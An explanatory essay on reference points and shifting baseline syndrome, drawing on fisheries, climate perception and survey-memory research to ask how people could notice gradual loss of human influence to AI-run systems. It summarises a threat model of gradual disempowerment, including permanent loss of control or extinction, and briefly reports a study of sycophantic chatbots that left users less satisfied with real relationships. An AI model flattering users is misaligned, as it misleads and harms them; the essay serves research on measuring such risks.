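# Choosing reference points for tracking gradual change, from fish stocks to human influence over AI-run systems

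## What a reference point is and why slow change goes unnoticed

A reference point is any state against which someone judges a current value. A doctor who calls 39°C a fever is comparing it with about 37°C, and a government that reports falling emissions is comparing them with those of some earlier year. The choice of reference point rarely matters much when change is fast, because almost any earlier date leads to the same conclusion, but it can determine whether anyone notices a slow change at all. Ecologists have worried about this for decades, since the things they count can dwindle over several human lifetimes. They call the problem shifting baseline syndrome, in which people change what they accept as normal, over generations or within one life, while the conditions themselves are changing. The same problem arises in measuring whether people are losing influence over economies, governments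 and cultures as AI does more of the work of running them.

The term "shifting baseline syndrome" comes from a one-page essay that the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly published in 1995, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Pauly had noticed that each generation of his colleagues took as its baseline the size and species mix of fish stocks at the start of their own careers, and measured later losses from there. By the time the next generation began work, the stocks had shrunk again, and the smaller stocks became its baseline. This could happen even when scientists were careful. It distorted their targets as well as their measurements, because a scientist who wants to restore a stock to health will aim for the condition it was in during his or her first years on the job.

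Pauly's remedy was to treat old anecdotes as data. In one of his examples, a colleague's grandfather was annoyed in the 1920s by bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. The story gives no tonnage, but it shows that tuna were once there, which a scientist whose data begin in 1970 has no other way of knowing. Pauly later said in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* that fighting the loss of memory requires information from the past, which many fisheries scientists dismiss as anecdotal.

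He was not the first to see the pattern. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) points to H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries superintendent. In 1903, Dannevig examined fishers' answers to whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or declining. The answers shifted steadily with the men's age, and he took this as evidence of how the supply was changing.

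A moving starting point can hide much of a decline. Suppose a stock shrinks by 2% a year while four scientists watch it in turn, each for a 25-year career. The share left after *t* years is 0.98 to the power *t*, or 13% after 100 years.

| Career | Stock at start (year 0 = 100) | Stock at end | Loss during the career | Loss since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–25 | 100 | 60 | 40% | 40% |
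| Years 25–50 | 60 | 36 | 40% | 64% |
| Years 50–75 | 36 | 22 | 40% | 78% |
| Years 75–100 | 22 | 13 | 40% | 87% |

All four correctly report a loss of about 40%. If the last one persuades the authorities to rebuild the stock to its level at the start of that career, and the plan succeeds completely, the sea will hold 22% of the original fish. A careful observer would probably still notice a loss as large as 40%, so the moving starting point hides the size of the total decline here, not its existence. People would miss the decline altogether only if they also forgot what they had seen themselves.

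### Two kinds of forgetting

The psychologist Peter Kahn came to a similar idea by interviewing children. For *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (1995), he and Batya Friedman talked to 72 first, third and fifth graders in Houston, Texas. Two-thirds said they knew about air and water pollution, and many could explain it well, but only one-third thought Houston had any. Kahn wrote in *Environmental Amnesia* (2015) that Houston was one of the most polluted cities in the United States and that on many days it smelled of its oil refineries. His explanation was that people understand pollution by comparing dirty places with cleaner ones, and these children had seen few cleaner places.

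Kahn named the wider problem environmental generational amnesia. As Kahn (2026) defines it in *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, each generation bases its idea of a normal natural world on the one it met in childhood, so as the damage grows, each generation takes a poorer world as normal. The Houston interviews support only part of this. They took place at one time, with children of similar ages, so they could not show a norm shifting between parents and their children. They do suggest why it might shift, because a child can know what pollution is and still not recognise it at home. Kahn doubts that later learning fully repairs this. He remarked in the University of Washington's *World gets bleaker for our children, contends psychologist* that adults come to understand that their baseline is wrong, but not at a visceral level.

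*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, a 2009 paper by Sarah Papworth and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of amnesia. In generational amnesia, younger people don't know about past conditions because they never experienced them and nobody told them. In personal amnesia, people who did experience the earlier conditions forget them, or their memories change until the past resembles the present. In a fishing village with generational amnesia, the old men remember big catches that the young men have never heard of. If the village has personal amnesia, even the old men believe that catches were always about the size they are now.

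Something close to personal amnesia can occur even when people's memory is intact. Kahn (2011), in *Technological Nature*, describes a 1982 study by Evans, Jacobs and Frager, who found that people who had lived with air pollution for a long time became desensitised to it and recognised it less readily, although such air still harms their lungs. Kahn sees generational amnesia as a form of adaptation also, and insists that adaptation can help, hurt or do neither. For anyone building an indicator, a lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

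Papworth and colleagues also set two requirements for calling something shifting baseline syndrome. The thing being observed must actually have changed, and people's perceptions of it must differ in the way you would expect from that change. In a declining fishery, for example, older fishers should recall more fish than younger ones do. Without the first requirement, a researcher could mistake nostalgia for evidence of decline. The second excludes cases in which people merely disagree, or are ignorant for reasons unrelated to the trend.

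Together, these conditions mean that a survey of opinions cannot establish the syndrome without a separate record of what happened. The record is most needed for personal amnesia, because if everyone has updated their memories, old and young people give the same answers and the survey looks reassuring. Asking elders can correct generational amnesia while they are alive, but only a record made at the time dependably protects against personal amnesia. There is less evidence on how often either kind occurs than the idea's popularity would suggest.

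### Four kinds of reference point

Suppose a woman's drive to work now takes 50 minutes. Whether that is bad depends on which of four kinds of comparison she uses.

A fixed baseline is a past year, period or condition that stays the same as time passes. If a commuter's drive took 30 minutes in 2010, when she started her job, and takes 50 minutes now, it has become 20 minutes longer. In 2040 she will still compare her drive with the 2010 time. A rolling baseline is a recent period that moves forward with time. If her average over the past twelve months is 49 minutes, the same 50-minute drive is only one minute longer than the baseline.

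A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what the value would be now if one cause had been absent. Say a warehouse has opened along her route, and a traffic model estimates that the drive would take 42 minutes without it. The warehouse then accounts for eight of the extra minutes, and other causes account for the remaining twelve. A normative target is a level that someone chooses because it seems good or sufficient, whether or not it ever existed. If she decided that 45 minutes was the most she would put up with, she is five minutes over.

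These answers don't contradict each other. She can use the fixed baseline to see how far things have moved since she began, the rolling baseline to see whether they are moving now, the counterfactual to estimate how much of the change the warehouse caused, and the target to decide whether to look for another job. People go wrong when they use one reference point to answer a question that requires another.

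A rolling baseline doesn't show how much of the shrinking fish stock has been lost in total. Measured against its average over the previous five years, the stock is about 6% below average in year 10, when 82% of the fish are left, and also in year 100, when 13% are. A rolling baseline does give a good warning if the decline speeds up. If the stock began shrinking by 4% a year instead of 2%, the gap would widen to about 12% within five years. The scientists Pauly described were in effect using a rolling baseline, one career long, while believing it was fixed.

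An old baseline needs to be justified like any other, and Alleway and colleagues give reasons not to assume that the oldest one available is best. Choosing a baseline means deciding when things start to matter, and can imply that whatever came before did not. Ecologists who picture a "pristine" past without people erase the Indigenous communities who had looked after the land for thousands of years, and colonial governments used that kind of picture to justify taking the land. When a depleted species recovers, people who grew up without it may also mistake it for an invader.

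### Gradual disempowerment

Human influence, meaning the extent to which people's choices and judgements determine what a social system does, has no agreed unit of measurement, unlike fish stocks, where everyone agrees on what to count. One prominent argument is that people could lose this influence gradually, without any single moment at which they lose it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, and ask what keeps them doing so. People exert some of this influence deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think most of it is implicit, because these systems need human labour and thought to run and so cannot neglect people too badly. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and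 productive, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small replacements of people by AI, without any sudden takeover. It requires no plotting by AI systems and no single leap in their abilities. If AI can do the labour and the thinking better or more cheaply, people are needed less. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can listen less to their citizens. Attempts to fix the problem may only move it elsewhere. For example, a state that taxes AI profits and hands out the money protects people's incomes, but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. On this account, the end state could be permanent and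 could include human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice that they were losing influence to AI-run systems. Their answer is mainly about coordination. They expect companies that gain from replacing people to use their wealth to influence the politics and culture that might have stopped them. Forgetting plays little part in their answer, yet the process they describe would be unusually easy to forget. After a coup, everyone can name the date and compare the present with what came before it. But if a ministry lets software sort its applications, then recommend decisions, then make the routine ones, each step is a small change from the previous arrangement, and no date stands out as the one to measure from.

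Rising prosperity could also hide a loss of human influence, because anyone tracking living standards would see an improvement. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of their scenario in which that share falls towards zero while people stay well off through investments or state payments.

The implicit part of the arrangement is also hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence", as the paper puts it. People today know only a state in which institutions need them, whereas the Houston children knew only the damaged one. The paper acknowledges that many of these systems lack "external reference points" for measurement. It still proposes indicators, such as AI's share of GDP or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, but leaves the critical thresholds as an open research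 question. If AI systems primarily made 20% of major corporate decisions, some people would be alarmed and others reassured, depending on what they compared the figure with.

The analogy with fisheries may fit worst on speed. The fish stocks Pauly described declined over several careers. If AI takes over a function within ten years, most of the people who knew the earlier arrangement will still be at work, so personal amnesia would matter more than generational amnesia.

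Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the premise that AI will spread smoothly through societies that barely resist. He expects people to reflect on what is happening, organise and fight over it, so that AI's path branches, reverses or differs from country to country. This is a serious objection to the forecast, but it does less to solve the measurement problem, because Jedlička also holds that people respond more to their interpretation of a technology than to its objective effects. People whose sense of normal has already shifted may object late, or only to the latest change.

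## Finding out how fast people's sense of normal moves

Anyone who counts on the public to raise the alarm about a slow loss needs to know how often and how quickly people's sense of normal shifts. Researchers have studied this mostly for environmental change. They have a fair amount of evidence on how often it happens and much less on how quickly. They have very little evidence about AI.

### How common the shift is

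For *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024), Soga and Gaston looked for every quantitative study that compared older and younger people's ideas of normal environmental conditions. They found 73 studies from 30 countries, containing 77 measures of perception. In many of them, researchers asked farmers about changes in rainfall or temperature, or fishers about the abundance of fish, and checked whether the answers varied with age or experience.

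The studies differed too much for Soga and Gaston to average the results, so they used vote counting. For each measure in a study, they recorded whether older people held the higher baseline, younger people did, or the results were mixed. If a study had several results for one measure, they recorded a direction only when more than 70% of those results agreed.

| What the study was about | Older people higher | Younger people higher | Unclear |
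|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 24 | 7 | 11 |
| Natural resource depletion, mostly fisheries | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Environmental degradation | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Biodiversity loss | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| All measures | 55 | 9 | 13 |

Older people had higher baselines on 55 (86%) of the 64 measures with a clear direction. A fair coin would land heads at least 55 times in about two of every billion sets of 64 tosses. Even if we count all 13 unclear measures against this pattern, the share is 71%.

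A vote count doesn't account for statistical significance or the size of the effect, so a survey of a dozen fishers counts as much as a survey of a thousand, and a trivial age difference counts as much as a huge one. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who thought their water had deteriorated was over 70% lower among the younger generations, while a few other studies found almost no difference. The count is therefore good evidence about the usual direction of the shift, but an indicator's designer can't use it to calculate how much to correct a survey.

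The underlying studies were also fairly weak. Their average quality score was 2.0 out of 5, and only half considered any other factor, such as gender, that might explain the age difference. Fisheries researchers often set out to find an age difference, and Soga and Gaston suspect that some who found none never published. Such publication bias could help explain the 22 to 1 split. But it would take 46 unpublished results in the opposite direction to level the overall count, so publication bias probably exaggerated the pattern rather than creating it.

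None of the 73 studies followed people over time, so they cannot distinguish a falling norm from lasting differences between generations. Most also lacked detailed records of past conditions, so they could not rule out errors of memory. Soga and Gaston doubt that such errors matter much, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was getting worse.

The biggest problem with applying this evidence to AI is that about 80% of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others who work directly with natural resources. These people see the resource every day and lose money when it declines. Most people don't see how a welfare office or a newsroom makes its decisions nearly as closely.

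Some evidence comes from people with less at stake. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, surveyed 1,018 people in a new district of Harbin, in northeastern China, and compared their answers with official records. The number of fish species in the local river had fallen from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020. In most cases, direct contact with nature did not help people understand how it had changed. People who took an interest in nature, or stayed longer on each visit, tended to do better. If the same holds for institutions, someone could use an automated service every week without learning much about how it has changed.

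A decline doesn't always produce the syndrome, either. In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) compared two Brazilian communities, one beside a degraded forest and one beside a protected forest. They expected the views of young and old to differ more beside the degraded forest, but views of how the supply of medicinal trees had changed were fairly similar across age groups. A result from two communities doesn't outweigh 55 votes out of 64, but it is a reason to check for the shift before assuming it.

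### How quickly the unusual becomes unremarkable

Age comparisons are a poor way to measure how fast people's sense of normal moves, because they only pick up differences that build up over decades. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used Twitter instead. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those about the weather in each county each week. They assumed that people comment on weather they find unusual, so the number of weather tweets is a rough measure of surprise.

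They then used a distributed-lag model to estimate how earlier weather affected that surprise. This is a regression that estimates a separate effect for a cause at each delay. The outcome was the number of weather tweets in a county in a given week. The causes were how far temperatures departed from the local 1981–1990 average that week and in each of the previous 15 years. The model also allowed for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

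People tweeted more about the weather during an unusually cold week in a cold season, but similar cold two to eight years earlier reduced those tweets. After more than five straight years of the same unusual cold, the two effects cancelled out and people no longer found it worth mentioning. Unusual heat became unremarkable even faster, though that estimate is less certain and comes only from humid places.

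Moore and colleagues turned these estimates into a formula for the temperature that people treat as normal in year *y*:

*B*(*y*) = *w*₂*T*(*y*−2) + *w*₃*T*(*y*−3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y*−8)

Here *T* is the temperature anomaly at that place and time of year, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Each weight reflects how strongly weather from that many years ago reduced comment, and weather from two to four years ago counts most. This is a short rolling baseline.

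Because the tweets cover less than three years, Moore and colleagues compared counties and times of year with different temperature histories, such as a place where early March had recently been warm and one where it had not. They did not follow the same people over a decade. Twitter users are not a cross-section of Americans, and the news may have influenced what some of them tweeted about, though media organisations seem to have sent under 5% of the tweets. Two to eight years is therefore a decent estimate for comment on ordinary temperatures, but it shouldn't be taken as a constant of human psychology.

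### Losing surprise without adapting

People might stop mentioning the cold because it no longer bothers them. They may have bought better coats and insulated their houses, which would be good news. Or they may still be miserable but have come to expect it. The number of weather tweets would fall in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which has happened.

Moore and colleagues therefore needed a measure of harm that didn't depend on people finding the weather remarkable. They used software to score how positive or negative the language was in tweets that contained no weather words. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, and still did after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperature. If people had adapted, this effect should have faded as the remarks did.

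This is the paper's most useful result for anyone designing an indicator. Complaints, news coverage and public comment measure surprise as well as harm, and surprise fades even if the harm continues. To know whether a fall in complaints reflects less harm, you need a second measure that doesn't depend on people noticing the change. Moore and colleagues had only one such measure, the tone of tweets, and people may have adapted in ways it missed. Still, their evidence clearly favours lost surprise over adaptation.

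They also projected their formula through the 21st century, using 40 runs of a climate model. Against a fixed baseline of 1981–2010, the United States became much hotter. Against the moving baseline, which represents what people would consider normal at the time, temperatures stayed only slightly above normal throughout, and 26% of years were cooler than normal.

The projection used RCP 8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, so its total warming is not a best guess at the future. Lower emissions would make the warming even harder to notice, because the gap between a steadily changing quantity and a moving baseline equals the yearly change multiplied by the baseline's average age. If temperatures rise by 0.05°C a year and people's sense of normal is on average four years old, each year feels 0.2°C warmer than normal. As with the shrinking fish stock, the gap is the same in year 80, when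 the total rise is 4°C, as in year 10. Halving the rate of warming would halve the gap to 0.1°C.

The same arithmetic suggests when people would notice a change in the role of AI. If software took over another ten percentage points of an agency's decisions every year, and the public's sense of normal was four years old, people would see a gap of 40 points, which is hard to miss. At one point a year, the gap would be four points, and few would notice. If the takeover stopped, the gap would close within eight years, whatever share of the agency's decisions the software had reached. Nobody has shown that people's sense of normal moves at this speed for institutions, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.

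Evidence from a different setting suggests a slower pace. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese written records of droughts and wet years between 1470 and 1900 with tree rings from the same region. The two agreed only modestly, but they agreed better when Song and colleagues judged each year's tree-ring value against a moving window of 20 to 40 years instead of the whole period, as if the record-keepers had compared each drought with those of their own lifetimes. The improvement was about 20% at best, from a low starting point, and tree rings are a noisy record of rainfall, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

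Both results can be right. A drought that ruins a harvest probably stays in memory longer than a chilly week in March, and Moore and colleagues expected storms, droughts and floods to be harder to normalise. People probably forget small, routine changes fastest, and the gradual replacement of people by AI would consist mostly of such changes.

### Displays that people notice

Showing gradual change differently might help people notice it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) recruited 799 Americans online and told them about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. Liu and colleagues matched the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

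People who saw the lake graph rated climate change's impact on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 among those who saw the temperature graph. The averages were 0.40 standard deviations apart (*d* = 0.40), a moderate effect. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, even though only the other group had seen any temperatures. The result also held with data from five real lakes.

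A separate experiment with 398 people helped to explain why. Liu and colleagues asked participants whether the graph they saw contained a changepoint, a sudden shift in the pattern. The researchers had generated all the data with a constant rate of change, so there was none. Yet 73% of those who saw the lake graph reported one, as did 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. People who reported a changepoint also rated the impact of climate change higher.

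A statistical model that looked for changepoints in an optimal way was also prone to the illusion, so carelessness alone doesn't explain it. Temperatures vary a lot from winter to winter, so a few warm winters look like ordinary variation. A lake either freezes or doesn't, and when a run of frozen winters gives way to a mixture, a sudden change in the odds is a natural explanation. The 56% is striking on its own, but some people may have been thinking of a single odd winter, because the experiment defined a changepoint as any point with a "pronounced deviation" from the usual pattern.

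There is a good case for presenting an indicator of human influence as a yes or no. If the public's sense of normal follows a few years behind events, a line that falls slightly each year will seldom look alarming, whereas "the council did not overrule its planning software once this year" is easy to grasp. The yearly record would resemble the lake's, with yes and no alternating for a while before no becomes the usual answer.

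People would probably see a break in the indicator and look for a cause. If the answers seemed to switch to mostly no in 2031, they might blame whichever mayor or software supplier arrived that year, even though the council's influence had been slipping since 2024. This would be a bad mistake to encourage about gradual disempowerment, which by definition has no sudden break. Critics who found the underlying data could also fairly say that the indicator exaggerates.

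A yes-or-no display with a threshold also gives no warning during most of a gradual decline. Suppose people decide 92% of an agency's benefit claims, and the share falls by five points a year. A display of whether people decide most claims will show "yes" for eight years, while the share drops to 52%, and "no" from the ninth. The switch suggests a turning point in the ninth year, although the share fell by the same five points as in every other year.

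Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of graph together where possible, and that seems right here too. The yes-or-no graph can attract attention as long as the continuous one beside it makes clear that the change was gradual. Their participants looked at one graph in one short sitting, so nobody knows whether the extra impact would last until a tenth annual report. People may get used to the display too.

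### Whether people are getting used to AI

There is very little direct evidence on how fast people come to see AI in work, news or public services as ordinary. Several organisations have surveyed people about AI repeatedly, but they mostly ask whether people are worried or comfortable. Those questions are closer to Moore and colleagues' measure of mood than to their measure of surprise. A person can find something both normal and bad, as the Twitter users did with the weather.

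Worry about AI has not faded. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of American adults are more worried than excited about AI's growing role in everyday life, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came by 2023, and the figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In Britain, King's College London (2026) found that the share of adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026.

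The flat stretch in the American figures is hard to interpret. AI became far more capable and more widely used between 2023 and 2026, but concern barely changed. Perhaps people had made up their minds, or perhaps their reference point moved. The survey question was about "increased use" but didn't specify a starting year, so each respondent had to choose one, and in 2026 many may have been comparing AI with what it was a year or two before. Steady growth judged that way would also produce a flat line. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and a question that named a year would have been more informative.

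Many people don't know that public services use AI, so they don't know there is anything to get used to. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reported that concern in the UK about using AI to assess eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in 2024/25. Only 18% of people had heard of this use. Most of those worried were presumably reacting to the survey's description of it, so the rise is weak evidence of how people respond to living with such a system.

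The evidence on news is a little better because it covers both what people think is happening and how they feel about it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered six countries, found that the share of people who thought journalists regularly used AI to edit spelling and grammar rose from 43% to 51% in a year. The share of the public using AI tools weekly nearly doubled, from 18% to 34%. Comfort with most uses of AI in newsrooms hardly changed, and only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. So a year of rapidly growing exposure did not make people noticeably more accepting, though one year is short even by the standard of the Twitter study.

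The gap is even clearer for work. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) gives the first results of a new British tracker, from April 2026, so there is no trend yet.

Experiments with chatbots show that some reactions can change within weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 1,996 people rated chatbots over a month. Chatbots that sought a relationship with them appealed to them at first, but the appeal faded, while their ratings of the chatbots' helpfulness held steady. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied chatbots that habitually agree with their users. After three weeks, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from such a chatbot as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied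 with their real social interactions. Both experiments concern private conversations, so they don't show how quickly someone would accept an automated decision on a benefit claim.

Younger people might take AI for granted sooner because they grew up with it. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly proposes that people who have known talking software since childhood may be more ready to believe that AI has a mind, and less shaken when they change their view. There are no data on this hypothesis yet. The American trend doesn't support the broader idea that young people simply stop worrying, since the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, the steepest rise of any age group.

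An AI version of the Twitter study would be feasible. Researchers could find agencies that adopted the same kind of system in different years, and count complaints and press reports about it in each. They would also need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on anyone complaining, such as the error rate in a random sample of decisions that independent reviewers check every year. If complaints about an automated service fell over five years while its error rate stayed the same, people would have got used to the errors. Uptake also varies enough between countries to compare them. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% across 48 markets in a year, but did not rise in the United States, the UK, France or Germany.

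## Asking people about change: memory errors and generational differences

When nobody measured a system before it began using AI, the obvious way to recover a baseline is to ask people who were there. An interviewer can ask officials how many cases they used to decide themselves, or ask the public whether ordinary people once had more say. These questions cost little to ask, but people may miss a change that happened or report one that didn't. A survey that asks only about the present avoids most of these errors. But if it runs for decades and younger people answer differently from older people, it's often impossible to tell from the answers alone whether the difference is due to their age or to when they were born.

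### Misdated events

People often remember events as more recent than they were, an error that survey researchers call forward telescoping. Someone who lost a welfare benefit 14 months ago may mention it when an interviewer asks about the past year. People also remember recent events as older than they were, though usually less often, according to *Respondent strategies for recall of crime victimization incidents*.

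Forward telescoping can occur without any tendency to compress time. In the model proposed in *Telescoping is not time compression* (1989), people's dating errors are as likely to be too early as too late, but they grow with time. Psychologists who tried to date past colloquia were off by a further 0.4 days for every day that had passed. People can therefore misdate an event from just before the reference period as falling within it, but they have no future events to misdate in the same way, so they can report too many events.

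Abate, de Brauw and colleagues (2020), in *Telescoping Causes Overstatement in Recalled Food Consumption*, measured the error with an experiment in Addis Ababa. They randomly assigned households to one of two interviews about 128 foods. One group reported what it had eaten in the last seven days. The other reported what it had eaten since a visit exactly seven days earlier, made by a supervisor in uniform so that people would remember it. The group without the earlier visit reported 16% more food by value, about one extra day's worth in a week. The journal version, *Telescoping error in recalled food consumption* (2022), gives a 95% confidence interval of 7.4% to 25.9%.

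Most of the excess came from protein-rich foods that families ate less often. This is probably because people estimate everyday items from a usual rate but try to recall each occasion for rarer ones, and only recalled occasions can have wrong dates. This could distort a survey about AI, because automated decisions may go from rare to routine while the survey is running. If people overstate the number of these decisions by 16% while they are rare and report it accurately once they are common, the survey will show a rise of only 72% when the true number doubles.

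### Rebuilding the past from the present

People who misdate an event are still remembering something that happened, but when asked about a past condition or opinion, they may have no stored answer. They then infer what it was probably like from how things are now.

Godlonton, Hernandez and Murphy, in *Do you remember?*, compared what smallholder farmers in four Central American countries reported about 2012 at the time with what they recalled a year later. Other things being equal, farmers who reported $10 more monthly income in 2013 also recalled $7.50 more for 2012. The income they had reported in 2012 barely predicted what they later recalled. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, since a farmer who misunderstands the question in 2013 will get the answers for both years wrong in the same way. The result is still discouraging, because the gap was only one year and income is a concrete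 quantity.

People misremember their political opinions in a similar way. *From Primary to Presidency* surveyed 602 Americans at three points during the 2016 election. Those who had changed their minds about a candidate remembered their earlier view as closer to their current one than it had been, and most didn't think they were prone to such errors.

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a theory that would explain this. People recall the past, on this theory, by first judging the present state and then applying a belief about whether such things stay the same or change. Someone who expects a training course to have worked would therefore remember being worse before it, even if the course taught them nothing.

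This theory predicts errors in both directions. People who assume that little has changed will remember a past much like the present, an error called personal amnesia, while those who assume that AI is taking over will remember having had more control than they did. If the theory is right, answers to a question about how much say people had in 2020 will partly reflect what respondents believe about AI.

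Rosy memory could add to the second error. Bad events tend to fade from memory faster than good ones, according to research summarised in *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023). But in *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Prati and Senik analysed surveys of more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, Britain and Germany, and found that on average people understated their past happiness. Happy people exaggerated how much their lives had improved, while unhappy people exaggerated how much theirs had got worse. Survey designers therefore can't correct for nostalgia by subtracting a standard amount.

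### A scale that moves

Asking only about the present removes the need to remember, but people may still change how they use the answer scale. Health researchers call this response shift. Vanier and colleagues define it as any observed change in answers that a change in the thing being measured doesn't fully explain. They give the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The patient then has a kidney stone, learns what much worse pain is like, and rates the same back pain at 3.

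That is recalibration, a change in the person's internal standard. People may also change how they weight the parts of a concept, or what they think it includes. A respondent might rate "having a say" at 7 out of 10 in both 2026 and 2040, but mean persuading an official the first time and choosing a software agent's settings the second.

The term comes from education research. In 1979 Howard and colleagues studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard thought it had changed their idea of what counted as dogmatic. To correct for this, the researchers added a "then-test", in which people rate their earlier state again immediately after rating their present one, so that both ratings presumably use the same standard.

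Suppose a caseworker rates her control over decisions at 7 before her office adopts AI and at 7 again five years later. In the then-test, she looks back and rates the earlier period at 9. Comparing the two original ratings shows no change, but comparing her current 7 with the retrospective 9 suggests that she lost two points of control and that her standard shifted by two points.

She could also have given the 9 because she now believes that AI takes control away from people, and adjusted her memory to fit. The then-test removes one error but relies on memory, which introduces others. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) put this objection in the title of their study of how people answer such questions, *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital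 patients, also found that recall bias was likely to affect their then-test answers. A then-test is useful as a warning that the scale may have moved, but it is a poor way to calculate the true change.

### Checking memories against logbooks

Fisheries offer a rare chance to compare people's memories with what they wrote down at the time. Thurstan, Buckley and colleagues (2015), in *Setting the Record Straight*, interviewed about 250 fishers in Queensland, Australia, about good, typical and poor daily catches at different points in their careers. They asked for catch records only at the end, so nobody could look up the answers first. Seventy-four fishers had usable records, some going back to 1964.

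The fishers remembered good and poor catches fairly well. A catch they recalled as good was larger than 89% of their recorded catches from that period, a poor one was larger than 18%, and neither figure changed significantly with time. They remembered typical catches less accurately. For the past year, their recalled typical catch was 11% above the recorded average, although the uncertainty range included zero. The overestimate grew by 0.65 percentage points for every year further back.

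This error would make a decline look worse. If catches had not changed in 30 years, a fisher with average memory errors would recall a typical catch of 130 from the start and 111 from last year, although the true value was 100 both times. The difference would look like a 15% decline. Older fishers would also seem to have a higher baseline than younger ones, which researchers usually take as a sign of shifting baseline syndrome.

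But this error is too small to explain the largest reported declines. For *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, Bender, Machado and colleagues (2014) interviewed 214 fishermen in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil. Line fishermen's best bluefish catches fell by about 70%, from about 1,200 kg in the 1960s to 370 kg at the time of the interviews. Memory drift as large as that found in Australia would create an apparent decline of about 23% over 50 years, and Thurstan and colleagues found no significant drift in how fishers remembered good catches. Landing records from 1992 to 2008 also showed a decline.

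Researchers disagree about which catches to ask fishers about. Castello, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Local knowledge reconstructs historical resource use*, questioned 396 fishers from 24 Brazilian fisheries and concluded that typical catches were the most reliable. But they compared every recalled catch with the average for the whole fishery, so an accurately recalled good catch counted as an overestimate. Thurstan and colleagues compared each fisher's memories with that fisher's own records, which is the fairer test of memory. Damasio, Lopes and colleagues (2015), in *Matching Fishers' Knowledge and Landing Data to Overcome Data Missing*, also found that 82 Brazilian fishers overestimated average catches for most species and were more accurate about their largest recent catches.

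Castello and colleagues show that a group's memory can be much more accurate than its members' individual memories. The median recalled typical catch was 5% below the recorded average, even though the median individual was off by 35%, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out. A designer who must rely on memory should therefore question many people rather than a few respected veterans. The errors will cancel only if people don't share a bias, and widespread beliefs about AI could easily create one.

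### A decline that repeated surveys don't show

Mastroianni and Gilbert provide the clearest evidence that people can remember a decline that the record barely shows. They found 177 survey questions about whether other people's morality had changed, put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said it had got worse. The proportion who said so showed no trend over those 70 years. In 59 other countries, most respondents reported a decline on 86% of such questions.

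If morality had been falling for 70 years, surveys about the present should have recorded worse and worse behaviour. To test this, Mastroianni and Gilbert collected 107 questions that pollsters had put to about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020, with each question repeated after at least ten years. For some questions, people reported whether others had treated them with respect the day before, or whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue during the past year. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers.

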